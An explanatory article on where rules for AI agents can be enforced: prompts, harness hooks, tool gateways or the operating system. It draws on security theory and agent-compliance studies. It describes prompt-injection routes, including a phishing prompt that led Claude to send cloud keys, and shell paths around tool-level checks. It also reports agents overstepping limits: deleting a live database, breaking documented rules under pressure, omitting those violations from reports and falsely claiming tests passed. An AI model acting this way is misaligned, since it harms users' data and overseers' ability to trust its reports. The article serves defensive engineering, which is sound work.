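# Where to enforce rules on AI agents' actions: prompts, harness hooks, gateways or the operating system

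## How an agent's request becomes an action, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and receiving their results. A coding agent, for instance, can edit project files, run shell commands and download packages. People who deploy agents set rules for these actions. They can write a rule into the model's prompt, or have software check each action against the rule at one of several later points before the action takes effect. A rule that holds at one of these points may fail at another.

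Five rules serve as examples from here on:

1. Never push to main. (To push is to upload changes; main is the branch that holds a project's shared, current code.)
2. Run the tests before committing. (To commit is to record a set of changes in the project's history.)
3. Data read from .env must not reach the network. (Projects commonly keep passwords and access keys in a file of this name.)
4. No refund of $500 or more without approval.
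5. Explain your reasoning before making changes.

All but the refund rule are close to statements that *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives as representative of the instruction files in 64 public software projects. An instruction file is a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, whose contents go into the model's context. The refund rule is a hypothetical rule for a customer-service agent. It is useful because the action it limits happens on somebody else's computer.

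### From request to effect

A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out its tool calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes this process in pseudocode as a loop. The harness starts a record of the run, with the user's task as the first entry, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a rationale and one or more tool calls. The harness adds the reply to the record, executes each call, adds the output, and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

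Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and is about to publish the fix. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it names the shell tool and gives a git command that pushes to main. The harness parses the request and hands the command to a shell, which starts git as a new process. Git has no direct access to the disk or the network, so it must use system calls to the operating-system kernel, for example to open a file or a connection. The kernel carries them out, data leaves the machine, and a remote server moves the main branch to the new version. Rule 1 is about that last change, and each earlier step is a chance to stop it.

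To issue a refund, the agent instead calls a tool server, a separate program that offers operations such as "issue refund" with named fields for the customer and the amount. Many agents reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that MCP specifies how the two sides communicate but not what the platform guarantees about execution. Other software has to determine whether a call is reversible or needs someone's authorization first. The money then moves inside a payment system, and the operating system under the agent handles only the network connection.

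Either route can start from a request that the user never intended. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Joos and Pradel distinguish the direct form, in which an attacker controls part of the task description, from the indirect form, in which the text arrives in a tool's output. The weakness lies in the design of the loop. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model that cannot tell them apart, and by default the model's output runs with the user's full authority. Models also make mistakes without an attacker. Important rules therefore have to hold even when the request is wrong.

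### Four enforcement points

An enforcement point is a place on the path from an agent's request to its effect where something checks a rule. The four main enforcement points differ first of all in the input they receive.

| Enforcement point | Input to the check | Rule 1 at this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Text: instructions, conversation, tool results | A sentence that asks the model not to push to main |
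| The harness, before a tool runs | A tool name with its arguments | A pattern that refuses shell commands that push to main |
| A gateway, i.e. a proxy in front of tool servers | A typed request and the server's response | A refusal of the "push" operation when the branch field is "main" |
| The operating system | System calls: programs started, files opened, connections made | A refusal to start git with a push command, or to connect to the code host |

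A check placed further down the path covers more routes to the same effect but has less information about the effect's purpose. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a git commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. The harness receives only a request to run the script, which doesn't mention the commit. This is called an indirect execution path because the effect happens inside a script, subprocess or program and never becomes a visible tool call. Joos and Pradel describe a starker case, in which a tool performs the harmless code patch check it advertises but also deletes a system file. The tool call and the output both look normal, and the deletion shows up only as a system call.

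The refund rule, by contrast, is easier to check at a gateway than at the operating system. A gateway receives the amount as a number in a named field and can compare it with 500. The operating system handles the same refund as a stream of bytes, usually encrypted, going to a server that the agent has good reason to contact. More generally, Zhou and Zhang (2026) say in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that confining processes and resources covers paths that checks on tool calls may miss, but its precision depends on how well the policy translates into the requests and objects at that level.

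One action can also need more than one permission. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Rule 3 depends on this distinction. The agent may have good reason to read .env, since the program it is testing needs the keys, and to use the network. The rule forbids only connecting the two acts, so a check that treats each act separately cannot enforce it without banning one of them.

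### Where a check sits and what decides

Discussions of agent security often conflate where a check runs with how it decides. Where it runs determines what information it can use. Its decision procedure, either a fixed rule or a model's judgment, determines whether the same information always leads to the same decision. A check is deterministic if it gives the same decision whenever the call, the policy and the recorded state are the same.

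That definition includes recorded state because many rules depend on what happened earlier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism as a cycle. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* in the current state *s*, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy function Π then evaluates *s′*. If Π(*s′*) is "block", the monitor keeps *s* as the current state and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

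For rule 2, the state could be a single flag that records whether the tests have passed since the last edit. A successful test run sets the flag to true, any edit sets it back to false, and Π blocks commits while it is false. Π may then allow a commit command and block an identical one five minutes later because an edit has changed the state. The check is still deterministic, because the same command and state always give the same result.

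This property is lost if a language model replaces Π. Steinder and Franke contrast operating system access controls, which evaluate policies in a formal language, with current agent guardrails, which use model-based classifiers and so add randomness to enforcement that should be deterministic. A model can make the decision at any of the four points. With a rule in the prompt, the acting model judges its own next step. At the harness or the gateway, a second model can assess each request. A check in the operating system is not automatically deterministic either. AgentBouncer uses a model there to judge individual system calls by how necessary and how safe they are for the task. It stores each answer, so a repeated request within one run gets the same decision, but the model judges the request again in a new run.

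One reason to accept this is that people write fixed rules before the task exists. Joos and Pradel argue that for open-ended software work, such rules end up too loose, too tight, or both. Whether deleting a directory is cleanup or sabotage depends on what the user asked for, and a model can take that request into account.

Zheng and colleagues compared two filters at the same enforcement point, the tool call, on 190 recorded stretches of coding work. One was a language model that allows or blocks each call, and the other was a fixed set of text patterns. They then repeated the comparison with a different language model throughout. Agreement between the two rounds, measured as Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.920 for the patterns and 0.592 for the model filter. The second round also replaced the agent under test and the model that graded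 the outcomes, which is probably why even the fixed patterns scored below 1. The figures therefore indicate how much results depend on the choice of model, not how often one model contradicts itself on the same input.

Determinism is also no guarantee of being right. A pattern that misses one way of writing a command will miss it every time.

A check that can only allow or refuse an action, whether it uses fixed rules or a model, must decide as soon as the agent proposes the action, and it can enforce only rules whose violation is already visible by then. *Kairos* (2026) argues that authorization often depends on things a monitor can only approximate, such as where a piece of data came from, so this kind of check must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. The paper proposes holding an effect back and releasing it later. Rule 4 needs something like this because the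 refund has to wait until a person has answered.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such checks comes from a study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It considered computers shared by many users, some of whom were not cleared for all the data. Any user might be malicious and able to write programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

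- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The other two requirements depend on the last one, because nobody has grounds for calling the system secure without being able to establish that the mechanism works in all cases. Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that limit suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

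The same study draws a distinction that applies almost unchanged to agents. The panel thought existing machines could support a reasonably secure query system if the monitor checked every reference to the database and users could only send queries. Once users could write their own programs, the panel saw no way to certify any commercial system of the time. An agent whose only tools are a few typed operations, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", resembles the user who sends queries. An agent with a shell can write and run its own programs, so it resembles the user who programs. Checking tool calls may be enough for the first agent but leave large gaps for the second.

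In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant invocation its usual name, complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle also applies during startup, recovery and maintenance, and under it designers should be suspicious of any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive", while others, such as giving each program the least privilege it needs, became staples.

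Agents make it harder still because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, a single action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services. Even the builder of a system may not know all its paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built into an operating-system kernel, first claimed 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. A rebuilt count found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated, and the paper withdraws the earlier claim. It now claims complete mediation for only two interfaces and discloses six unguarded paths at the system-call level. Few papers publish such a correction, and it is a reason to ask how anyone claiming full coverage compiled their list of paths.

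Li and colleagues apply Anderson's requirements to agents and find that rules in the prompt meet none of them. Their finding implies that the check must move out of the model, but this is easy to do badly. In their experiments on coding agents, access checks were in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still succeeded through the shell.

### Three tests for each layer

Anderson's requirements are so strict that most deployed checks would fail them. The four enforcement points can instead be compared on three tests derived from those requirements, each of which a check can meet partly or fully.

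Determinism is a criterion because people must be able to analyse the mechanism. Engineers can work out what a fixed rule will do with a given call, but they can only sample a model's behaviour and estimate how often it errs.

Constant invocation means that a check runs on every action. If an agent can write and run code, the check must also cover actions it takes indirectly, such as through a script it wrote. Each layer can be assessed by which routes to the same effect bypass its check.

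Ease of misconfiguration includes tamper-proofing, since a common mistake is to leave the rules where the agent can edit them, and it also includes everything the deployer has to supply. *Agenra* (2026), which checks tool calls with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, requires the application to correctly define the tools and their effects, classify the data sources, name the trusted lookups and control who issues approvals. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If a trusted directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will follow its instructions correctly and the message will still go to the wrong person.

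Two settings are easy to overlook. The first is the default for a call that no rule mentions. Saltzer and Schroeder advised refusing it, because a user who is wrongly refused will complain, whereas one who is wrongly admitted may go unnoticed. The second is what happens when the check itself breaks because a script crashes or a server doesn't answer in time. A check that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. If the approval service behind rule 4 goes down, failing closed makes customers wait for their money. Failing open lets refunds of any size go out, and the agent's behaviour may look normal throughout.

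## What agents' rules say, and what a checker must see

Before choosing where to enforce a rule, a deployer needs to know what a check must observe to apply it. A check can enforce a ban on one command just by recognising that command, but it needs a record of the first action to enforce a rule about the order of two. Zheng and colleagues counted how often each kind of rule occurs in the instruction files of software projects. They classified individual statements, whereas earlier studies had classified whole files or sections.

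### The survey

The survey covers 64 public code repositories on GitHub as they stood on 23 May 2026. Zheng and colleagues favoured recent projects that build AI agents, and excluded inactive projects and those with fake popularity ratings. The median project had 20,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Together the projects had 84 instruction files with 2,116 statements, each expressing one claim or constraint.

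Language models did most of the labelling. Model-based agents read the files twice, extracted the statements with their line numbers, and labelled each one in four ways: whether it is a rule or a description, its topic, what a check would have to observe, and what further information a check would need. A script confirmed that the statements covered every file completely and matched its wording. Separate agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, cross-checked the result. Human annotators then reviewed 100 of the statements and found no labelling errors, which makes an error rate much above 3% unlikely. But it is unclear from the paper whether the annotators chose labels themselves or approved existing ones, which would be a weaker test.

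Of the 2,116 statements, 64% were policies, meaning they require, forbid or put conditions on something the agent does. The rest describe the project, for example by naming the programming language it uses. One repository had no policies, while in another they made up 97% of the statements. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 1,361 policies into four classes by what a check must observe.

| What a check must observe | Share of policies | Example |
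| --- | --- | --- |
| Only meaning: reasoning, communication, style of output | 17% | Rule 5 (explain your reasoning) |
| The contents of files | 38% | A preferred way of declaring variables in code |
| A single event: one command, file access or connection | 29% | Rule 1 (never push to main) |
| An event together with earlier events | 16% | Rules 2 and 3 (tests before commits, .env data) |

The largest class contains none of the five example rules. It consists mostly of code conventions, for which developers already have linters, tools that scan source files for patterns that break a convention. Zheng and colleagues classify the last three classes as observable by the system, which gives their headline figure of 83%. Only the last two classes, 607 policies or 45% of the total, concern events that their operating-system engine can check, so their count does not support their claim that most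 policies need enforcement in the operating system. Even in those two classes, a check in the harness is enough for a single command that the agent issues openly.

Rules that require a checker to remember earlier actions are a small share of the total, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. Some set the order of actions, as rule 2 does. Others require related files to be updated together ("update docs when behavior changes"), set a release checklist, or make one action trigger another.

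All of these projects write software, most are popular, and many build agents themselves. A company that runs customer-service agents probably has more rules like the refund limit and fewer about code style. Instruction files may also leave out rules that a project enforces by other means. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected an older and larger sample of 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Its content analysis found test procedures in 75.9% of files but security in only 14.8%, so rule 2 is typical of what developers write down, unlike rule 3.

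### What the wording leaves out

Enforcing a rule takes more than knowing its class. Zheng and colleagues found that 26.4% of the 1,127 policies a system can observe name every command, path and pattern a check would need. Another 64.2% depend on facts about the project, and 9.4% on the current task.

Rule 1 belongs to the first group. Rule 2 depends on the project, because a check must specify which command runs the tests. For one project in the Go programming language, Zheng and colleagues turn the rule into a condition on commits: `go test` must have finished successfully since the last change to any Go file. Somebody had to supply the test command, what counts as passing, and which edits make an earlier pass out of date, since none of these is in the English sentence. Zheng and colleagues also class rule 3 as dependent on the project.

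The survey did not include rule 4, the refund rule, but it did include a similar ban on updating dependencies (the outside code a project uses) without approval. Zheng and colleagues class that ban as a single event that depends on the task. The refund rule works the same way, because the request doesn't show whether somebody has approved the refund. The rule's wording also leaves unclear whether the $500 limit applies to each refund or to all of a customer's refunds together. If it applies to all of them together, the check must also add up the earlier ones.

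Rules that a checker needs memory to enforce are also the least complete, since 95% of them depend on the project or the task, compared with 58% of the rules about file contents. A vendor therefore can't cover them with a fixed set of checks, and someone has to read the project before writing the checks. ActPlane gives this job to the agent, on the grounds that it has read the project anyway.

The facts can also go out of date, for example when a project changes its test command. The evidence is mixed on how well developers maintain instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers revise them often, in small additions. But Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had never changed after their first commit. The median age of those files was only four months, which explains part of the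 difference.

Even the 26.4% may be too high. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and warns that whoever formalises it must identify every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". "Never push to main" has the same problem, because more than one program or interface can change a remote branch.

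### What refusing an action can achieve

Schneider's main result concerns mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, such as firewalls and the reference monitor that Anderson proposed. These mechanisms have no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

P(σ) means that the run σ complies with the rule, where a run is a sequence of steps. Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce only rules that meet three conditions.

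1. P judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs.
2. A violation is permanent. If a finite run τ breaks the rule, so does every continuation: ¬P(τ) implies ¬P(τσ) for all σ.
3. A violation shows after finitely many steps. If σ breaks the rule, so does some finite beginning of it: ¬P(σ) implies ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i.

The second condition is needed because a run can end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation and rely on a later step to repair it. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Each forbids a bad event that a monitor can detect when it is about to happen.

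Rule 2 is a safety property. The bad event is a commit made when the tests haven't passed since the last edit, and nothing the agent does afterwards undoes it. Enforcing the rule doesn't ensure that the tests ever run, because an agent that never commits also complies. Schneider gives the similar example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't prevent the seller from stopping altogether.

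"Always finish with a summary", however, fails the second condition. A run breaks the rule if it ends without a summary, but until then the agent can still comply by writing one in the next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where refusing a step would help. Rewording the rule partly solves this. If ending the session is a step that the harness controls, "do not end the session before writing a summary" is a safety property, although the agent may still loop until its budget runs out. Besides refusing steps, a harness can run the tests itself before each commit or ask the model again for the missing summary, which takes it outside the family that Schneider analysed.

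Some safety properties remain unenforceable because the monitor cannot control the event that violates them. If a company requires an answer to every refund request within ten minutes, a monitor can easily detect a missed deadline, but it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on how long a user may have to wait for a resource.

The theory also implies that a monitor refusing everything enforces every safety property perfectly, because extra refusals never break one. A count of prevented violations is therefore of little use in judging a check without a count of the legitimate work it blocked.

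Rule 5, like rule 2, requires one thing before another. A fixed check in the harness can require the model to write some text before its first edit, but a person or another model has to judge whether that text explains the reasoning.

### Why secrecy needs more than one run

Rule 3 could mean only that no copy of the data in .env may leave the machine. More strongly, it could mean that the data may not influence anything that leaves the machine, because an outsider could infer the secret from that influence. The stronger reading corresponds to noninterference, a concept from Goguen and Meseguer. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) explains that, under their definition, removing every command from users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe.

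Suppose .env contains a single secret bit and the agent posts "build passed" on a public page. If it would have posted the same words with the other bit in the file, the post reveals nothing about the secret. If it would have posted "build failed", anyone who knows how the agent behaves can work out the bit from the post. The actual run is identical in both cases, so a monitor that watches only this run can't tell them apart, and the rule fails Schneider's first condition.

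If a system's output depends only on a secret input and a public input, noninterference requires that changing the secret alone never changes the output. A counterexample is a pair of runs with the same public input but different secrets and different outputs, so *Hypercontracts* (2021) classes noninterference among the conditions that take at least two runs to refute. Even two runs may not settle the question for a language model, because its output can vary by chance when the input stays the same.

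Systems that have to decide during a single run therefore enforce a stricter rule. Schneider describes a monitor that starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks every message the program tries to send. If this rule were applied to .env, an agent that read the file would lose network access for the rest of the session, even for a harmless package download.

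Labels narrow the restriction. The system labels the data in .env, passes the label to each program that reads the data and each file that such a program writes, and refuses network connections only to programs that carry the label. In ActPlane, which works this way, a label means that information from the source may have reached the object along paths the system observes. The method can therefore block a program that read the file but sends nothing secret, and it can miss data that travels along a path the system doesn't observe.

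Labels also reveal a problem with rule 3 itself. Many coding agents use a model on a remote server, so when the harness puts the contents of .env into the model's context, it sends them over the network. Taken literally, rule 3 lets the program under test read the file but forbids such an agent from reading it, unless the deployer makes an exception for the company that runs the model.

### How many projects use more than text

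Projects can supplement their instruction files with settings that the harness itself applies, such as permission rules and hooks. Permission rules allow or refuse particular tool calls. Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, for instance before a tool call. Few public projects include these settings.

*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent count. In March 2026 the researchers searched 36,710 actively maintained software repositories for the configuration files of five coding agents and found some in 4,738. Of these, 4,463 (94%) had instruction files and 101 (2%) had hooks. Among the 2,525 repositories set up for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 16.4% had a settings file and 3.8% had hooks. A settings file can contain permission rules but also unrelated options, so probably fewer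 than 16.4% had permission rules in that file. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), the same group's study of a February snapshot, found instruction files in 90.6% of 2,853 configured repositories, often with no other kind of configuration. Both studies used the same search tool and similar filters, so the second adds little independent support.

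Madatha found that only 31 of the 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5%, declared what the agent was permitted to do. Among workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project, 33% declared permissions. Madatha calls the result indicative because the program that searched for declarations was fragile, and missing even a few would noticeably change the percentage. He also works for a company and proposes his own tool to fill the gap. The comparison is also uneven because any workflow file can contain a permissions section, whereas many of the agent files are plain instructions, in which a permission would have no effect.

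All these counts cover only files inside the project's repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some developers keep their agent settings in a separate personal configuration repository. Companies can also set permissions centrally, and GitHub can refuse pushes to a protected branch whatever the agent's settings are. Agents may therefore be subject to controls that the counts miss, but a developer who downloads one of these projects usually gets its rules for agents only as written instructions for the model.

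## Rules written into the prompt

A developer can add a rule to the prompt without installing anything, by writing it in an instruction file, the user's request, or the system prompt (standing text that comes before the conversation). The harness sends the rule to the model with the rest of the prompt, but the rule works only if the model follows it.

### How a sentence influences the model

For each model call, the harness joins the system prompt, tool descriptions, instruction files and the record of the run into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has produced a reply or a tool call. A rule such as "Never push to main" is a few tokens among many thousands. It makes a command that pushes to main less likely but can't make it impossible, because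 no step in this process checks the finished command against the rule.

Markers in the sequence show whether a piece of text comes from the deployer, the user or a tool. Developers train models to prioritize some of these sources over others, and in particular to treat tool output as information, not as orders. The resulting order of priority is a tendency, and it differs between models. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight models from late 2025, using 32 coding tasks, each with one pair of contradictory instructions. When the user contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the user in 67% to 96% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94% of cases. When the system prompt and the user contradicted each other, the models shared no common order of priority, with one following the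 system prompt in 36% of cases and another in 60%.

The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but every model gave the project's documentation the lowest priority. That is a problem for rules in files like CLAUDE.md, because a user who types "get this fix out now" may override a rule without knowing it exists.

### How often agents comply

In the main part of OctoBench, the instructions don't contradict each other. Ding and colleagues ran the same eight models on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses and recorded every step. Each task has a list of yes-or-no checks, 33 on average, that cover all the instructions in force, and three language models graded the results. The agents passed 80% to 86% of the checks, but they passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 28%. If its failures had been independent of each other, that figure would have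 been below 1%, so its failures cluster in certain tasks. When the researchers listed the failed checks in the request and ran the task again, the share of fully compliant tasks rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

Results from real projects are more mixed. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 6,541 commits that coding agents made in 268 repositories. They used language models to extract instructions from the projects' files and to write a script that tests each instruction against a commit, which produced results for 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median instruction applied to only three commits, but most of it remained among instructions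 that applied to at least five.

The 59.8% could be too high or too low. When the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts by hand, only 67 tested what the instruction meant. Some treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. Many others reported compliance whenever they found nothing to test, and the researchers could filter out only some of those cases. The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that never received the instruction, so some of the "followed" instructions may describe what agents do anyway.

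The wording of a rule also affects how often agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested one simple, harmless rule in four writing styles. The rule told Claude Code to put a specified comment directly under the first line of every Python function it added or changed, and a session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Even with the most effective style, Opus 5 broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions.

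### When the rule blocks the task

Some rules, such as putting comments under functions, don't stop an agent from finishing its work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on rules that do. In each of its 97 office scenarios, the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. In one, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The user has handed over the job and left, so the agent should do what it can, then stop and report.

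In one version of each scenario, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. The researchers also ran each version with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was system prompt lines about completing the task, a sentence in the request telling the agent not to stop early, and up to six automatic messages that sent it back to work. Code checked whether the agent had changed the protected item, so these violation rates don't depend on a model's judgment.

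| Where the rule appears | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had nearly always read the document. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool result. In 87 of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it, according to a language model's review of the transcripts. Agents most often cited the user's goal as justification. The same model reviewed 178 violations from both versions, and in 52 of them the agent took an exception path, such as an emergency option, after the normal path had failed. Agents often left the violation out of their final reports.

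These percentages are averages over 12 open models. Every scenario forces a conflict, so they don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The models also varied widely. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Still, all 12 models broke rules in a document more often than the same rules in the user's request. For rules in an instruction file that the harness loads at the start, the rate is probably somewhere between the two.

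The pressure can come from a line in the prompt that deployers hardly notice. In half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before receiving any automatic message. Many agent prompts already include an instruction to continue until the task is done, so a deployer who adds a prohibition should look for such an instruction and add that stopping and reporting is an acceptable result.

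The best-known case of an agent breaking a written prohibition outside a test happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, after he had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

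### What long sessions do to a rule

In OctoBench, compliance generally fell as the number of exchanges grew, although Claude Opus 4.5 held steady. Longer sessions may also contain harder tasks, so length alone may not explain the decline. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) more cleanly isolates one kind of failure, in which an agent receives a safety constraint early in the conversation but no longer follows it when it later resumes the task. No attacker is involved. The researchers compared 412 matched cases and found the failure in all seven models tested, with a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5.

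A rule can also disappear from the text. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so in a long session many harnesses replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary keeps the task but omits "ask me before deleting anything", the model continues without the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies how systems drop such side constraints. In its test with an agent harness, compliance was only 73.4% with the full conversation still in context, before any loss from compaction.

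Rules that a user types during a conversation exist only in its history, so they are the most likely to be lost when that history is summarized. A harness can protect an instruction file by reinserting it after each summary.

### Ambiguous and contradictory rules

An agent can do damage by following a rule too strictly. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file and a set of small programming projects, then evaluated their work with tests the agents couldn't see. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment. The caller supplies this code so that a repeated request takes effect only once. Another rule required the agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Dhuri had not noticed that the two rules could conflict.

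Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the key to operations where the task hadn't mentioned one. Its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests had passed, when it had passed its own tests but failed more than half of the hidden ones. Dhuri concedes that the agent's reading is defensible, since the file also contained an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

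The experiment is small. Codex CLI worked on 12 projects, once per condition, and Dhuri wrote the file and the tests and did the manual scoring alone. But one case is enough to show that a developer who tests a rules file with one agent can't assume another will interpret it the same way.

### Harmful instructions from outsiders and from the user

An attacker's text enters the same sequence as the rule, and the model may follow that text instead of the rule. Training against prompt injection has made such attacks much harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that roughly 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time, the success rate rose to about 5% to 6%. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that reads public web pages or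 bug reports, where an attacker can easily keep trying. Both figures come from the model's developer, and they measure resistance to attacks, so they are only weak evidence of how well the model follows a particular project's rules.

This training helps much less when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine setup task, but one of its steps was to read a file of cloud access keys and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repetitions of the prompt, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

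Anthropic explains that defences in the model depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It adds that a person given the same script would have done the same. Because all 25 runs used one prompt, the result doesn't estimate how often phishing works in general. Anthropic also doesn't mention any written rule against sending keys, and a sentence like rule 3 might have lowered the number of successful attacks. That rule would still have conflicted with an instruction the attacker wrote and the user supplied. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach would have stopped the attack.

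### Why prompt rules are still worth writing

A prompt can cover the 17% of policies in Zheng and colleagues' survey that concern only meaning, such as rule 5. The alternative is to have a person or another model read the output.

Rules in the prompt also help the agent plan. A hard check can block a push to main, but an agent that has already read in the prompt that changes go to a separate branch for review has no reason to try. Voria and colleagues discuss work by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents use a tool far more often if an instruction file names it.

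When an agent attempts fewer forbidden actions, later checks have fewer to refuse and fewer chances to miss one. There is weak evidence from Dhuri's experiment that a rules file can reduce such attempts. Without the file, the coding agent OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, it tried to use the token once in five runs, and a separate filter blocked that request. But five runs are far too few to establish an effect, and across the three agents in this part of the experiment, attempts to cross a boundary were about equally rare with the file (2 in 45 steps) and without it (3 in 45).

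Writing rules into the prompt adds little cost. Dhuri's file added about three cents to a three-step task in Claude Code. Other studies found larger effects, but in opposite directions. A study by Lulla and colleagues, cited by Voria and colleagues, linked instruction files to 16.6% lower token use, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found about 20% higher costs.

### Common mistakes

The simplest way for a rule to fail is never to reach the model. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, while many other agents look for AGENTS.md, so if a project has only one of these files, some of its developers' agents may run without the rules. To avoid this, Dhuri had to install identical copies of the rules file under four names.

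Agents seldom look for rules on their own. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies about AI-written contributions. In 347 runs without any hint about the policy, the agents opened the file that contained it 12 times. Quoting the policy in the prompt helped with some rules. The share of runs in which the agent disclosed its involvement rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. But the agents rarely followed rules that they could keep only by leaving the task undone, as in the Unfinished-Bench scenarios. Where the policy banned AI contributions, three agents never refused the work, even when the prompt quoted the ban, and GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs. No agent handed the work over to a human when the policy required it.

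Outdated rules are harder to measure. Madatha's count of files that had never changed suggests that such rules are common, but Dhuri planned a test with a stale rule and never ran it. An agent will probably notice the error if a file names a test command that no longer exists. But if the old command still runs and covers only half of the code, the agent can follow the rule and still commit untested changes.

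Attackers can also exploit instruction files. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in a CLAUDE.md file returns every time the agent starts. An agent allowed to edit its own instruction file can therefore make a successful injection permanent, which is a reason to have a person review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code.

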